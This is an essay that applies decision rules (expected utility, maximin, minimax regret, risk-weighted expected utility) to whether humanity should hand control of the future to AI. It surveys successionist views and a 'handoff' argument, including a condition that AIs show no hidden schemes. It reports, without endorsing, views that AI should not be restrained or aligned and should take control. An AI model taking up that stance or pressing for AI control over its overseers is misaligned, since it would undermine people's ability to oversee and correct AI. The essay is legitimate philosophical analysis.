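# Risk-averse and ambiguity-averse decision rules applied to handing the future to AI

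## The choice between keeping control and handing it over

In AI succession, AI systems replace humans as the beings who control, and perhaps populate, the long-term future. Some philosophers, scientists and technologists think humanity should bring this about deliberately once the machines are good enough, but many other people do not want it. Neither side can know beforehand what the successors would do. The future might be far better than anything humans would have achieved, or it might contain nothing of value.

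Handing the future to AI, or succession, is a gamble, and decision theorists disagree about how to choose when results are uncertain. The standard advice is to go by the average result, weighted by probability. Under more cautious rules, a chooser might look only at the worst case, give bad outcomes extra weight, or refuse to rely on a single set of probabilities. Hardly anyone has applied these rules to succession in print, so we have to work out what they imply from general results and worked examples. The numbers in those examples are illustrations, not estimates.

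### Who wants AI to take over, and in what sense

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel profiled the most committed advocates of handing control to AI, whom Samuel calls successionists. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes Samuel's definition, in which successionists believe that AI is humanity's rightful heir and could become its moral superior. They therefore think it wrong to restrain AI, or even to align it with human values, and they would hand over the world even if humans then went extinct.

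A second version of the report, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, describes an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it. He promotes the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond humans that they would want it to replace them. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that.

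Faggella also hosts a podcast, The Trajectory, whose guests have included the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. The episode's title, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes the handover conditional on the AIs being conscious. In Faggella's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and artificial minds that design their own successors, and thinks that wasting the chance of a more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than the loss of our species. Before the present generation of AI, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argued in *After The Humans Are Gone* that the best thing for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be to build intelligent machines and then usher in our own extinction.

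Some people who favour AI succession want humans to survive it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) distinguishes successionists from people who favour "handover", in which humans survive, perhaps in great comfort, but an AI directs their civilisation. Teslo quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Both positions count as AI succession because AIs end up in control, but they differ over whether humans are still there.

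In November 2026 the heads of AI companies joined the argument. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei distinguishes letting AI govern society from letting it finish a specific task, such as designing a cancer drug. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

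Some observers doubt that these denials settle much. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements but argues that the AI companies have no better plan than handover, and that every alternative is at least as bad except not building superintelligence. The American public is much less divided. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that when the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 adults about such futures, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

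### The argument for handing off

The most developed recent case for giving AIs control is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. It argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, and that these should be AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result.

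AIs are supposed to be better decision-makers than humans for three reasons. They could have any virtue to a much higher degree, because their makers build them with moral aims in mind, whereas no such aims guided human evolution. They could get hard factual questions right, such as how to divide resources in space without wasting them on competition. And they could decide fast enough to keep up with very rapid technological change, when human deliberation might be too slow to stop a disaster.

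The claim that so much depends on this choice rests on a comparison of three kinds of future. In an optimal world, decision-makers are guided by the correct values. In a compromise world, they are guided by a reasonable bargain between moral views. In an unguided world, no particular set of values guides them, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. Together, these guesses imply that an unguided world has less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. A handoff "done correctly" would probably lead to the optimal world if there are moral truths to find and to the compromise world if there are none. Without a handoff, Bentham's Bulldog expects the unguided world.

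The losses are so steep partly because of disagreement in population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare, while critical-level theorists hold that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare passes some threshold. If the most efficient way to produce welfare is to create enormous numbers of barely good lives, a critical-level theorist's ideal world might have about 1% of the value that a totalist thinks possible. Philosophers have not settled which view is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that most people would act on the answer even if an AI told them. Few people now reorganise their lives around moral conclusions, even ones they accept.

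These are one writer's guesses, and the essay leaves much of the support for them to later instalments. There is also a gap between the comparison and the recommendation. A handoff done correctly goes up against human control as it would probably turn out, flaws included. So the percentages are about how much a successful handoff would be worth, and they leave open how likely success is. On that, Bentham's Bulldog offers words like "decent" and "reasonably likely" and a list of conditions for the AIs to meet before they take most critical decisions:

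- There is strong evidence that they have no hidden schemes, either from friendly conduct when they could have misbehaved or from research that reads their motives off their internal workings.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths.
- They remain willing to revise their values, so that whatever they happen to value at the start does not become permanent.
- Their preferences are coherent and much more stable than those of present-day models.
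- They are intelligent enough for the decisions in question, and vastly more intelligent than humans before they take over most of them.
- They have done well at lower stakes, for example in running a company, and have then advised humans on high-stakes decisions for a time.

The list does not include consciousness, which is the only condition in the title of Rees's interview. The difference makes sense because an AI that replaces humanity is itself supposed to be the source of value, so it has to be a being whose life can go well. An AI that governs could in principle feel nothing and still do a great deal of good, provided that the humans or digital minds it looks after can feel.

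### Empty futures and terrible ones

A handover can fail without anyone suffering. Suppose the successors trade, do science and spread between the stars, but none of them has any experiences. If value depends on experience, their civilisation would be worth nothing, however successful it looked from outside, because nothing would go well for anyone in it. Whether machines can be conscious is an open question, so nobody can rule this failure out by looking at how capable the successors are.

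The future could also be empty because our successors pursue worthless aims. They might, with great ingenuity, use the resources of whole galaxies to copy one arbitrary pattern. If they felt nothing, the future would lack both experience and worthwhile aims. If they enjoyed the work, how good that future was would depend on one's theory of value. A hedonist, for whom only pleasure and pain count, would give credit for their enjoyment, while someone who thinks a good life needs worthwhile pursuits might give little or none. Wright (2026) discussed two similar questions with Faggella in *AI After Us*: whether it matters that the AI is sentient, and which kinds of succession to avoid.

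A future full of suffering is a different kind of failure from an empty one, because it would be worse than no future at all. An empty future is neither better nor worse than no future, since it contains nothing good or bad. It is therefore a natural zero point for a scale of value, with good futures above it and terrible ones below. Human extinction with no successors would also be at zero, if one counts only what comes afterwards.

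Futures with negative value can also arise under human control. Bentham's Bulldog worries about them mainly in that case, because people might ignore the interests of digital minds or spread factory farming across the galaxy. People can also disagree about whether a given future has negative value. A totalist would celebrate an enormous population of barely good lives, while a critical-level theorist might consider it worse than nothing.

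### Expected utility and the standard example

Decision theorists divide a choice into options, states and outcomes. Options are what the chooser can do, and states are the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control. An outcome is what results from taking a given option in a given state. The simplest version of the succession problem has two options: Keep, which leaves humans in control, and Hand over, which permanently gives control to AI successors. It also has two states, which differ in what the successors would do with the future if they had it.

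| | Successors would make a very good future (probability 0.3) | Successors would leave the future empty (probability 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 10 | 10 |
| Hand over | 100 | 0 |

The Keep option scores 10 in both columns because what the successors would have done does not matter if humans stay in charge. Treating the human future as certain is a simplification, and so is leaving out every outcome below zero.

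The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

$$EU = p_1 v_1 + p_2 v_2 + \dots + p_n v_n$$

The expected utility of Keep is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 = 10, and that of Hand over is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore clearly prefers to hand over.

Only a large change in the probability would reverse the maximiser's choice. Hand over has an expected utility of 100p, where p is the chance that the successors make a very good future. This exceeds Keep's value of 10 whenever p is greater than 0.1. At p = 0.11, the maximiser still hands over, accepting an 89% chance that the future will be empty. In general, the maximiser hands over when the chance of success exceeds the value of Keep divided by the value of success.

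The guesses in the handoff essay can go into the same formula, although Bentham's Bulldog does not set the problem up this way. If Keep is the unguided world, with a value of 10, then a compromise world is worth more than 100, so the standard example is a cautious version of the case in which there are no moral truths. An optimal world is worth more than 1,000, which lowers the required chance of success to below 1 in 100. Bentham's Bulldog does reason about averages elsewhere in the essay, citing an estimate from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human, and concluding that handing over would "in expectation" benefit billions of beings for each human who lost political influence.

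The threshold also falls if Keep gets worse. *Why I am not a successionist* opposes choosing AI successors over human descendants, but agrees that a worthy successor would be worth trying to build if human extinction were nearly inevitable. In the example, Keep would then be worth almost nothing, so almost any chance of success would be enough to justify handing over control.

The position of zero does not affect which option comes out ahead. If 50 is added to every number in the table, Hand over still leads by 20, at 80 against 60. But a statement such as "this future has less than 10% of the value of that one" makes sense only if zero has a fixed meaning. The threshold of 0.1 also depends on failure scoring exactly zero. If failure could be worse than an empty future, the successors would need a better chance of success.

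### A bet that humanity makes once

One common reason for choosing the option with the best average outcome is that doing so tends to give better results over repeated bets. Imagine ten civilisations, each facing the standard example, with independent results. If all ten keep control, their total is 100. If all ten hand over, the total is lower than 100 only if every handover fails, which has a probability of 0.7^10, or about 3%. A planner responsible for all ten could hand over with some confidence.

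This bet has a 70% chance of leaving humanity worse off than if it had kept control. Because humanity has only one future, it can't count on gains from repeated bets to offset a loss. This does not refute expected utility, because its defenders also have arguments about consistent preferences that don't depend on repetition.

Handing over control might also be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog considers this objection and answers that human control carries the same danger, since humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. On this view, it isn't obvious that leaving power with humans, who may later pass it to AI, is safer than giving it to AI, which may later pass it back. The reply has some force against the idea that keeping control is automatically the safe option. But people who keep control this year can usually hand it over next year, whereas people who have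 given it to a superintelligence get it back only if the superintelligence lets them. Bentham's Bulldog partly concedes this by proposing that an early handoff should be reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. A handoff that humans could really reverse would be less risky than Hand over, which is permanent.

There may not be a single moment of choice. Bentham's Bulldog compares a good handoff to the way each generation gradually takes over from the last without anyone deciding that it should, but still expects some discrete decisions, such as whether to give AIs control of the legal system. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a handover without such decisions, in which people simply stop understanding finance, politics and science. Gradual change gives people time to learn and to stop. But it also splits the gamble into steps that each seem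 too small to be a bet on the entire future, so someone who would refuse the bet in the table could still end up making it.

### Reasons for refusing the bet

Many people looking at the table would choose Keep. They might have quite different reasons, which matters because each reason corresponds to a different correction to the calculation.

A risk-avoidant chooser accepts every number in the table but objects to weighting outcomes by their probabilities, and gives worse outcomes more weight than that. This person thinks a 70% chance of losing the whole future should count for more than 70% of the decision. To prefer Keep in the standard example, the chooser has to give success a weight below 0.1, less than a third of its actual probability.

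Another kind of chooser accepts averaging but doesn't believe the 0.3. Suppose two urns each hold 100 balls, and drawing a white ball wins a prize. If the first urn is known to hold 30 white balls, drawing from it is a matter of risk, meaning that the result is uncertain but its probability is known. If the number of white balls in the second is unknown, the chooser faces ambiguity, meaning that the evidence does not fix a single probability. Succession looks much more like the second urn, since there are no past successions from which to estimate a success rate. Suppose the evidence supports only a range for the chance of success, from 0.05 to 0.5. The expected utility of Hand over then ranges from 5 to 50. Keep's 10 falls inside that range, so the chooser can't rank the two options by expected utility without first deciding how to handle the range.

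One can also accept the averaging and the 0.3 but dispute the 100. A successor civilisation might contain ten times as many happy lives as a human one without being ten times as good, if value is concave, meaning that extra happy lives add less value when there are already a great many. If success is worth less than about 33, its expected utility at a probability of 0.3 is below 10, and an ordinary maximiser of expected utility keeps control.

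Suppose an oracle establishes that the chance of success is exactly 0.3. Someone whose only worry was ambiguity would now hand over control. The risk-avoidant chooser and the one with concave values would still refuse, because they had already accepted that number. Most of the conditions in the handoff essay also concern the probability of success. Tests, track records and evidence about motives can raise that probability or give it a firmer basis, but they don't settle how much weight to give an empty future, or whether ten times as many happy lives is ten times as good.

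Some opposition to succession does not depend on uncertainty. The critic in *Why I am not a successionist* would prefer a future in which humanity's own descendants spread across the planets, even if they spread more slowly and produced less total value by some impartial count. For someone who thinks this way, 100 is the wrong value for a successful handover, and using a different rule for handling risk will not correct it.

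## Maximin and Rawls's conditions for using it

Maximin, the most cautious of the rival rules, does not use probabilities. A maximin chooser compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is best. In the standard example, the worst outcome of Keep is 10 and the worst outcome of Hand over is 0, so a maximin chooser keeps control.

Better odds would not change that choice. If the successors had a 99% chance of making a very good future, handing over would have an expected utility of 99, but its worst outcome would still be 0. Raising the utility of the very good future from 100 to a billion would not change the choice either. One practical advantage of maximin is that the chooser only has to rank outcomes from worst to best, without deciding whether a successful handover is worth ten or a hundred times as much as human control.

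### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), imagined a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is tedious and badly paid but close to home. The other is excellent, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so the New Yorker would have to fly there, with a small risk of dying in a crash. A maximin chooser compares only the worst outcomes, and death is worse than a tedious job, so they take the local job, however safe flying is and however good the Chicago job would be. By the same reasoning, a maximin chooser could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

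Harsanyi argued that maximin violates a requirement of continuity, because it lets a very unlikely misfortune determine the whole decision, no matter how small its probability becomes. The standard example has this problem. If researchers cut the chance of an empty future from 0.7 to one in a thousand, and then to one in a billion, the maximin chooser still keeps control. The chooser switches to Hand over only if the chance then falls to exactly zero, because the worst outcome of Hand over rises to 100.

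### What Rawls required

Harsanyi was criticising the political philosopher John Rawls, who agreed that maximin is a bad rule for most decisions. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a revised edition of his 1971 book, used it for one unusual choice. He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place in it they would have. He compared the principles he favoured to those a person would pick if an enemy were going to assign that place. Rawls thought maximin plausible only in situations with certain features, which he borrowed from the economist William Fellner:

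- The chooser cannot know how likely the outcomes are, or has only extremely insecure estimates.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rules out have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

The case for maximin is clearest when all of these features are present to the highest degree. Rawls added that people have more reason to distrust probability estimates when a decision is fundamental and they must justify it to others. A permanent handover to AI, which Rawls did not discuss, would be that sort of decision.

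The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy, where many governments and treaties endorse some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even before science has established the danger. Critics call the principle vacuous, extreme or irrational. Gardiner replied in *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (2004) that a core version escapes these charges if people apply it only where Rawls's conditions hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he also required the threats to be realistic in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). His everyday example was buying insurance. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024) observe in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change…* that philosophers increasingly advocate a principle of this kind for possible catastrophes.

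Thalos (2009), in *There is no core to precaution*, rejects the idea that precaution comes down to a decision rule and compares it to navigation, where different precautions suit different stages of the journey. Much of the caution people recommend about AI fits this view. Testing a system or making a step reversible is a precaution, but it doesn't rank Keep against Hand over.

Climate change fits Gardiner's principle fairly well. Some possible outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probabilities of abrupt changes. Gardiner also cited a widely accepted estimate that stabilising emissions would cost only about 2% of world production, which makes it easier to claim that people care little about what they would give up. That claim is harder to make about succession, because in the standard example a chooser who keeps control gives up a chance of a future ten times as good. Gardiner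 noted that critics of the principle are often really disputing whether its conditions hold, and there is much room for that dispute in the case of succession.

### How unknown the odds are

Any estimate of the odds is insecure because there are no past successions to learn from. But people deciding about succession can study the AI systems they have, and they can expect to learn more. The people behind Rawls's veil are in a much worse position, because they have no basis for any estimate and can't list the situations they might end up in.

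The earlier range for the chance of success, 0.05 to 0.5, is very wide. But a maximin chooser would treat it exactly like a range from 0.95 to 0.99, even though the difference surely matters. Some cautious rules, such as maxmin expected utility, do use the range. So insecure odds are a reason to distrust a single number, but they don't by themselves justify ignoring everything known about the odds.

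The uncertainty may also shrink. If AIs met the conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets for a handoff, the estimates would be less insecure and the case for maximin would be weaker, although doubts about whether they are conscious would probably remain.

Knowing even less would not make maximin easier to defend, because the chooser must list the possible outcomes to find the worst one. Without some limit, the list will include every disaster anyone can imagine. Gardiner's realism requirement limits the list to realistic threats, but it is hard to say which threats are realistic without a rough idea of how likely they are. A future with no conscious beings should count as realistic on any sensible version of the requirement, if only because machine consciousness is still an open question.

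*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation than aversion to ambiguity for both the precautionary principle and Rawls's view that inequalities should benefit the worst-off. If that is right, a chooser could know the odds of succession precisely and still have a reason to focus on the worst case.

### Caring little about the upside

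Rawls's second condition is the hardest for succession to meet. Someone who thinks, like Bentham's Bulldog, that the best future is worth more than a hundred times as much as an unguided human one can't also claim to care very little about gains above the human minimum.

The numbers in the standard example conflict with the condition. They are supposed to measure how good the chooser considers each outcome, and 100 is much more than 10. A chooser who cared little about anything above 10 would value a successful handover at perhaps 11. The expected utility of Hand over would then be 11 times the chance of success, which exceeds 10 only if that chance is above about 0.91. Keep would have the higher expected utility at every probability from 0.05 to 0.5, so the chooser would not need maximin to justify it.

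It is also hard to see why value should stop mattering just above the minimum. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* makes a similar point against Rawls. On his own account, a person's plan of life is made up of smaller plans that can succeed separately, so it isn't a single goal that one either reaches or misses. A civilisation's future seems even less like a single goal, because it consists of a great many lives and projects, each of which can go well or badly whatever happens to the rest.

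According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition in terms of incommensurable values, meaning that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A chooser could then admit that successful successors would be magnificent and still refuse to risk an empty future for their sake. The scale from 0 to 100 can't represent this attitude, because on that scale a large enough gain always makes up for a loss of 10. The chooser has to explain why losing everything is a different kind of loss.

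### Whether an empty future is unacceptable

Rawls's examples of outcomes that people could hardly accept include slavery, serfdom and serious violations of liberty. These are terrible for the people who live under them, whereas in an empty future nobody's life goes badly. A totalist, who adds up everyone's welfare, would see an empty future as a loss of 10 compared with Keep. Keeping control when the successors would have done well means missing out on 90, nine times as much.

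Other people will find this way of counting bizarre. An empty future would be the end of everything anyone has ever cared about, with no possibility of recovery. If nothing good followed the handover, the people alive at the time would also have died or lost whatever made their lives worth living, which is much closer to the kind of outcome Rawls had in mind. If the successors looked after humans well for a thousand years before the future became empty, people alive today would have less to complain of on their own behalf.

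The answer therefore depends on whether one objects to an empty future because of the good it lacks or because of what it destroys. Totalists can give only the first reason, which applies equally to the good that humanity would lose by refusing a successful handover.

### Moral views that fit

Totalists don't meet Rawls's conditions because they care a great deal about the upside. The same is true of critical-level theorists, as long as the successors' lives would be good enough to count as an improvement.

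On a sufficiency view, a lasting and decent human civilisation is good enough, and even a far larger or happier one would add little. An empty future is still a disaster, because it falls so far short of enough. If the probability estimates are also very unreliable, all of Rawls's conditions hold.

Person-affecting views fit less reliably. They hold that a future can be better or worse only for people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The successors' happy lives would not count in favour of creating them, while the deaths of existing people would count heavily against a handover. But a good handover might also cure diseases and greatly extend existing people's lives, and someone who expects that will care about the upside.

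If the critic in *Why I am not a successionist* thinks even a successful handover is worth less than human control, the critic doesn't need maximin to reject a handover. Handing over would offer no chance of a better outcome, so any sensible decision rule would favour Keep.

This is roughly what Harsanyi would have predicted. He granted that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but thought it did so only where maximising expected utility would do as well or nearly as well. Rawls's own illustration fits this pattern. It has three decisions, each with three possible gains in hundreds of dollars: −7, 8 or 12 for the first, −8, 7 or 14 for the second, and 5, 6 or 8 for the third. Maximin picks the third. If the three circumstances are equally likely, the third also has the highest expected gain, about 6.3 compared with 4.3 for each of the others. With succession, the sufficiency view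 also leads to Keep by ordinary averaging, unless success is very likely. The choice depends more on maximin itself for someone who thinks that no gain could outweigh an empty future.

Rawls discussed a case in which the two rules lead to different choices. One option yields either 0 or *n*, and the other yields either 1/*n* or 1. When *n* is 1,000, a maximin chooser gives up a chance of 1,000 to be sure of at least 0.001. Rawls conceded that this becomes irrational once *n* is large enough. For his theory of justice, he replied that such extreme cases can't arise, because in a just society the better-off can gain only in ways that also help the worst-off. Nothing similar limits the gap between a human future and a successor future. Advocates of handing over believe the gap is that large, so they have described the kind of case in which Rawls would drop maximin.

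Rawls also answered Harsanyi in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), where he called maximin "a macro not a micro principle", meant for large social questions and not for, say, how a doctor should choose between patients. Harsanyi thought this a singularly inept defence. He argued that a country dividing up its medical resources faces the doctor's problem too, and asked how many people it takes before morality changes. Rawls was defending maximin as a standard for distributing goods fairly, which he warned in the same paper is very different from the maximin rule for choosing under uncertainty. His reply therefore doesn't directly support using that rule to decide on succession, even though succession is about as macro as a decision can be.

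### When the worst cases tie

So far, Keep has had a guaranteed value of 10. Rawls's argument needs a guarantee like this, since his chooser turns down further gains because a satisfactory minimum is already secure. But the 10 is a simplification, and human control doesn't guarantee a satisfactory minimum. Humans could destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or an engineered disease and leave nothing of value behind. It would be hard to argue that an empty future under AI is realistic but this threat is not.

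Once the table includes that possibility, Keep yields either 10 or 0 and Hand over yields either 100 or 0. The worst outcomes are equal, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. This is true even if humans have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying themselves and the successors have a 99% chance of failing. Maximin therefore permits both options here, although critics say precaution forbids every option.

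Maximin gives a stranger result if the worst cases are not quite equal. Nick Bostrom pointed out that humanity can never eliminate every risk of extinction, so the worst case of any policy is that everyone dies very soon. The worst cases then differ only in how much people enjoy the time they have left. He concluded that a follower of maximin ought to start partying as if there were no tomorrow. In the case of succession, the choice between Keep and Hand over could depend on which option would make people's last days more pleasant if extinction were imminent. Gardiner's realism requirement helps a little because it rules out extinction tomorrow, but it still allows for extinction within the next few centuries.

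Rawls suggested comparing societies by how well their worst-off people do and, if that is equal, by how well the second-worst-off do, and so on upwards. Applying the same procedure to outcomes could break the tie, though Rawls did not use it for that. Suppose there are four equally weighted states, one for each combination of whether humans would survive under Keep and whether the successors would succeed. Listed from worst to best, Keep yields 0, 0, 10, 10 and Hand over yields 0, 0, 100, 100. The first difference is in third place, where Hand over is ahead by 90, so the tie-breaker favours giving up control.

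That result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Successors could leave the future empty because they feel nothing, or because they feel nothing and also pursue worthless aims. If these count as separate states, there are six combinations. Keep then yields 0, 0, 0, 10, 10, 10, and Hand over yields 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100. The first difference is in fourth place, so Keep wins. The ranking has changed only because the same possibilities are divided into more states. Using probabilities would normally prevent this, since splitting a possibility in two also splits its probability.

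### Minimax regret

Maximin also leaves out the benefits lost through caution. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, reports a similar criticism that strong versions of the precautionary principle direct attention only to the worst case. Minimax regret counts missed opportunities, and it too works without probabilities. An option's regret in a given state is how much less it yields than the best option for that state. The chooser picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

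In the original version of the standard example, where Keep is certain to yield 10, the regrets are as follows:

| | Successors would make a very good future | Successors would leave the future empty | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 − 10 = 90 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 90 |
| Hand over | 100 − 100 = 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 |

The largest regret is 90 for Keep and 10 for Hand over, so minimax regret favours giving up control. Regret here is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same state, so it can be calculated even for an empty future where nobody would feel regret.

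Both rules can sound like sensible caution, and writers on the precautionary principle disagree about which of them captures it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody fully understands why. Adding a chemical might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail. The death of the lake would be a loss of 12, and the chemical would cause a loss of 5 by harming animals that drink the water. The worst result of adding it is a loss of 17, if the lake dies anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is a loss of 12, so maximin favours doing nothing. But doing nothing could lead to a regret of 7, if the chemical would have worked, while adding it could lead to a regret of at most 5, so minimax regret favours adding it.

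Hansson favors maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding bad outcomes, especially the worst ones. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. On Hansson's view, Keep is the cautious choice in the standard example, but someone who worries more about wasting an enormous opportunity could call the opposite choice cautious.

Minimax regret handles small probabilities no better than maximin, which rules out a handover if there is any chance of failure. If Keep is worth 10 and failure 0, minimax regret favours Hand over whenever success is worth more than 20, however unlikely success is. If success were worth 100 but had a probability of one in a million, handing over would have an expected utility of just 0.0001, and minimax regret would still favour it.

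Adding an option that nobody takes can also reverse the result. Suppose there were a third plan, worth 95 if the successors would have left the future empty and 0 if they would have made it very good. The largest regret for Hand over rises to 95, because in the bad state it is now worth 95 less than the best option. The largest regret for Keep stays at 90, and the third plan's is 100. Minimax regret now favours Keep, although the values of Keep and Hand over have not changed.

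## Giving worse outcomes more weight: risk-weighted expected utility

Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) uses probabilities, unlike maximin and minimax regret, but lets a cautious chooser give worse outcomes extra weight. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends it as a more permissive version of expected utility, in which people can be more or less cautious than an expected utility maximiser and still be rational.

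### How the rule works

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) explains the arithmetic with the example of a trip to the beach. The trip is worth 2 in cold weather, 3 in warm weather and 6 in hot weather, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

Starting with the worst outcome and working upwards gives the same total. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2. It has a 0.8 chance of being worth at least 3, an improvement of 1, and a 0.4 chance of being worth 6, a further improvement of 3. The sum is 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.

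A cautious person might think that a 0.8 chance of an improvement should add less than 0.8 of its value, because the improvement may not happen. Buchak therefore applies a risk function, r, to each probability before multiplying it by the improvement. If r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16, so the trip is worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3 = 3.12.

In general, suppose an option's possible outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities u₁, u₂ and so on up to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as uᵢ. Then:

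$$REU = u_1 + r(P_2)(u_2 - u_1) + r(P_3)(u_3 - u_2) + \dots + r(P_n)(u_n - u_{n-1})$$

The risk function r must equal 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 1, and it must never fall as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, so that it gets steeper as p rises, the chooser is risk-avoidant. In the most extreme case, r equals 0 for every probability below 1, so an improvement counts only if it is certain, and the rule becomes maximin. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) allows infinite weights, so that someone can give the worst case priority and still prefer better odds.

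### Two reasons to refuse a coin toss

In Buchak's example, Alice and Bob would each rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk getting nothing. Expected utility theorists have to explain both refusals by supposing that the second $50 is worth less than the first, which is true only for Alice. With r(p) = p², the coin toss is worth only $25 to Bob, even though he values every dollar equally.

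Buchak argues that to make a decision, people need goals, beliefs and a policy on how much to risk for the chance of something better. She thinks two people who agree on all the values and probabilities can reasonably have different policies. Expected utility theorists hold that the only rational policy is to choose the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

Explaining all caution by concave utility also has strange consequences. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich or poor they were. If concave utility is the reason, this person must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount of money. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining a billion.

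### The Allais preferences

The best-known evidence against expected utility comes from a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |

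Most people prefer A to B because A guarantees a million. Most also prefer C to D because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize.

No expected utility maximiser can have both preferences. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Without those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between D and C. Preferring A requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u($0), and preferring C requires it to be smaller. Together, the two preferences violate the sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore events in which two options have the same result (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, 2022).

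An REU maximiser can have both preferences. Suppose that $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121. A risk-avoidant chooser with this r gives more weight to a one-percentage-point increase in probability when it produces certainty. Raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.0199 to its weight, whereas raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.0021.

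Common preferences might still be mistaken. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) defends these preferences on the grounds that people stand by their reasoning even after hearing the case against it. In an early experiment by Kenneth MacCrimmon, 40% of subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the argument for them as the more logical one. In a second version, only 50% picked that argument. Adam Oliver later tested the same pattern with health outcomes, and 14 of 38 people showed it. Only seven of the 14 gave reasons for both choices. Of those seven, two gave reasons of the kind that REU captures and three gave a mixture, so Buchak's explanation has some support, but not much.

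### How good the odds must be

Buchak's examples are about money, health and charity, but the rule is easy to apply to the standard example. Keep is certain to yield 10, so its REU is 10. Hand over yields at least 0, with a 0.3 chance of 100 more. With r(p) = p², that chance gets a weight of 0.09, so Hand over's REU is 9. This risk-avoidant chooser therefore keeps control, whereas an expected utility maximiser, who scores the options at 10 and 30, hands it over. The risk-avoidant chooser would also hand over control if the prize were 112 instead of 100.

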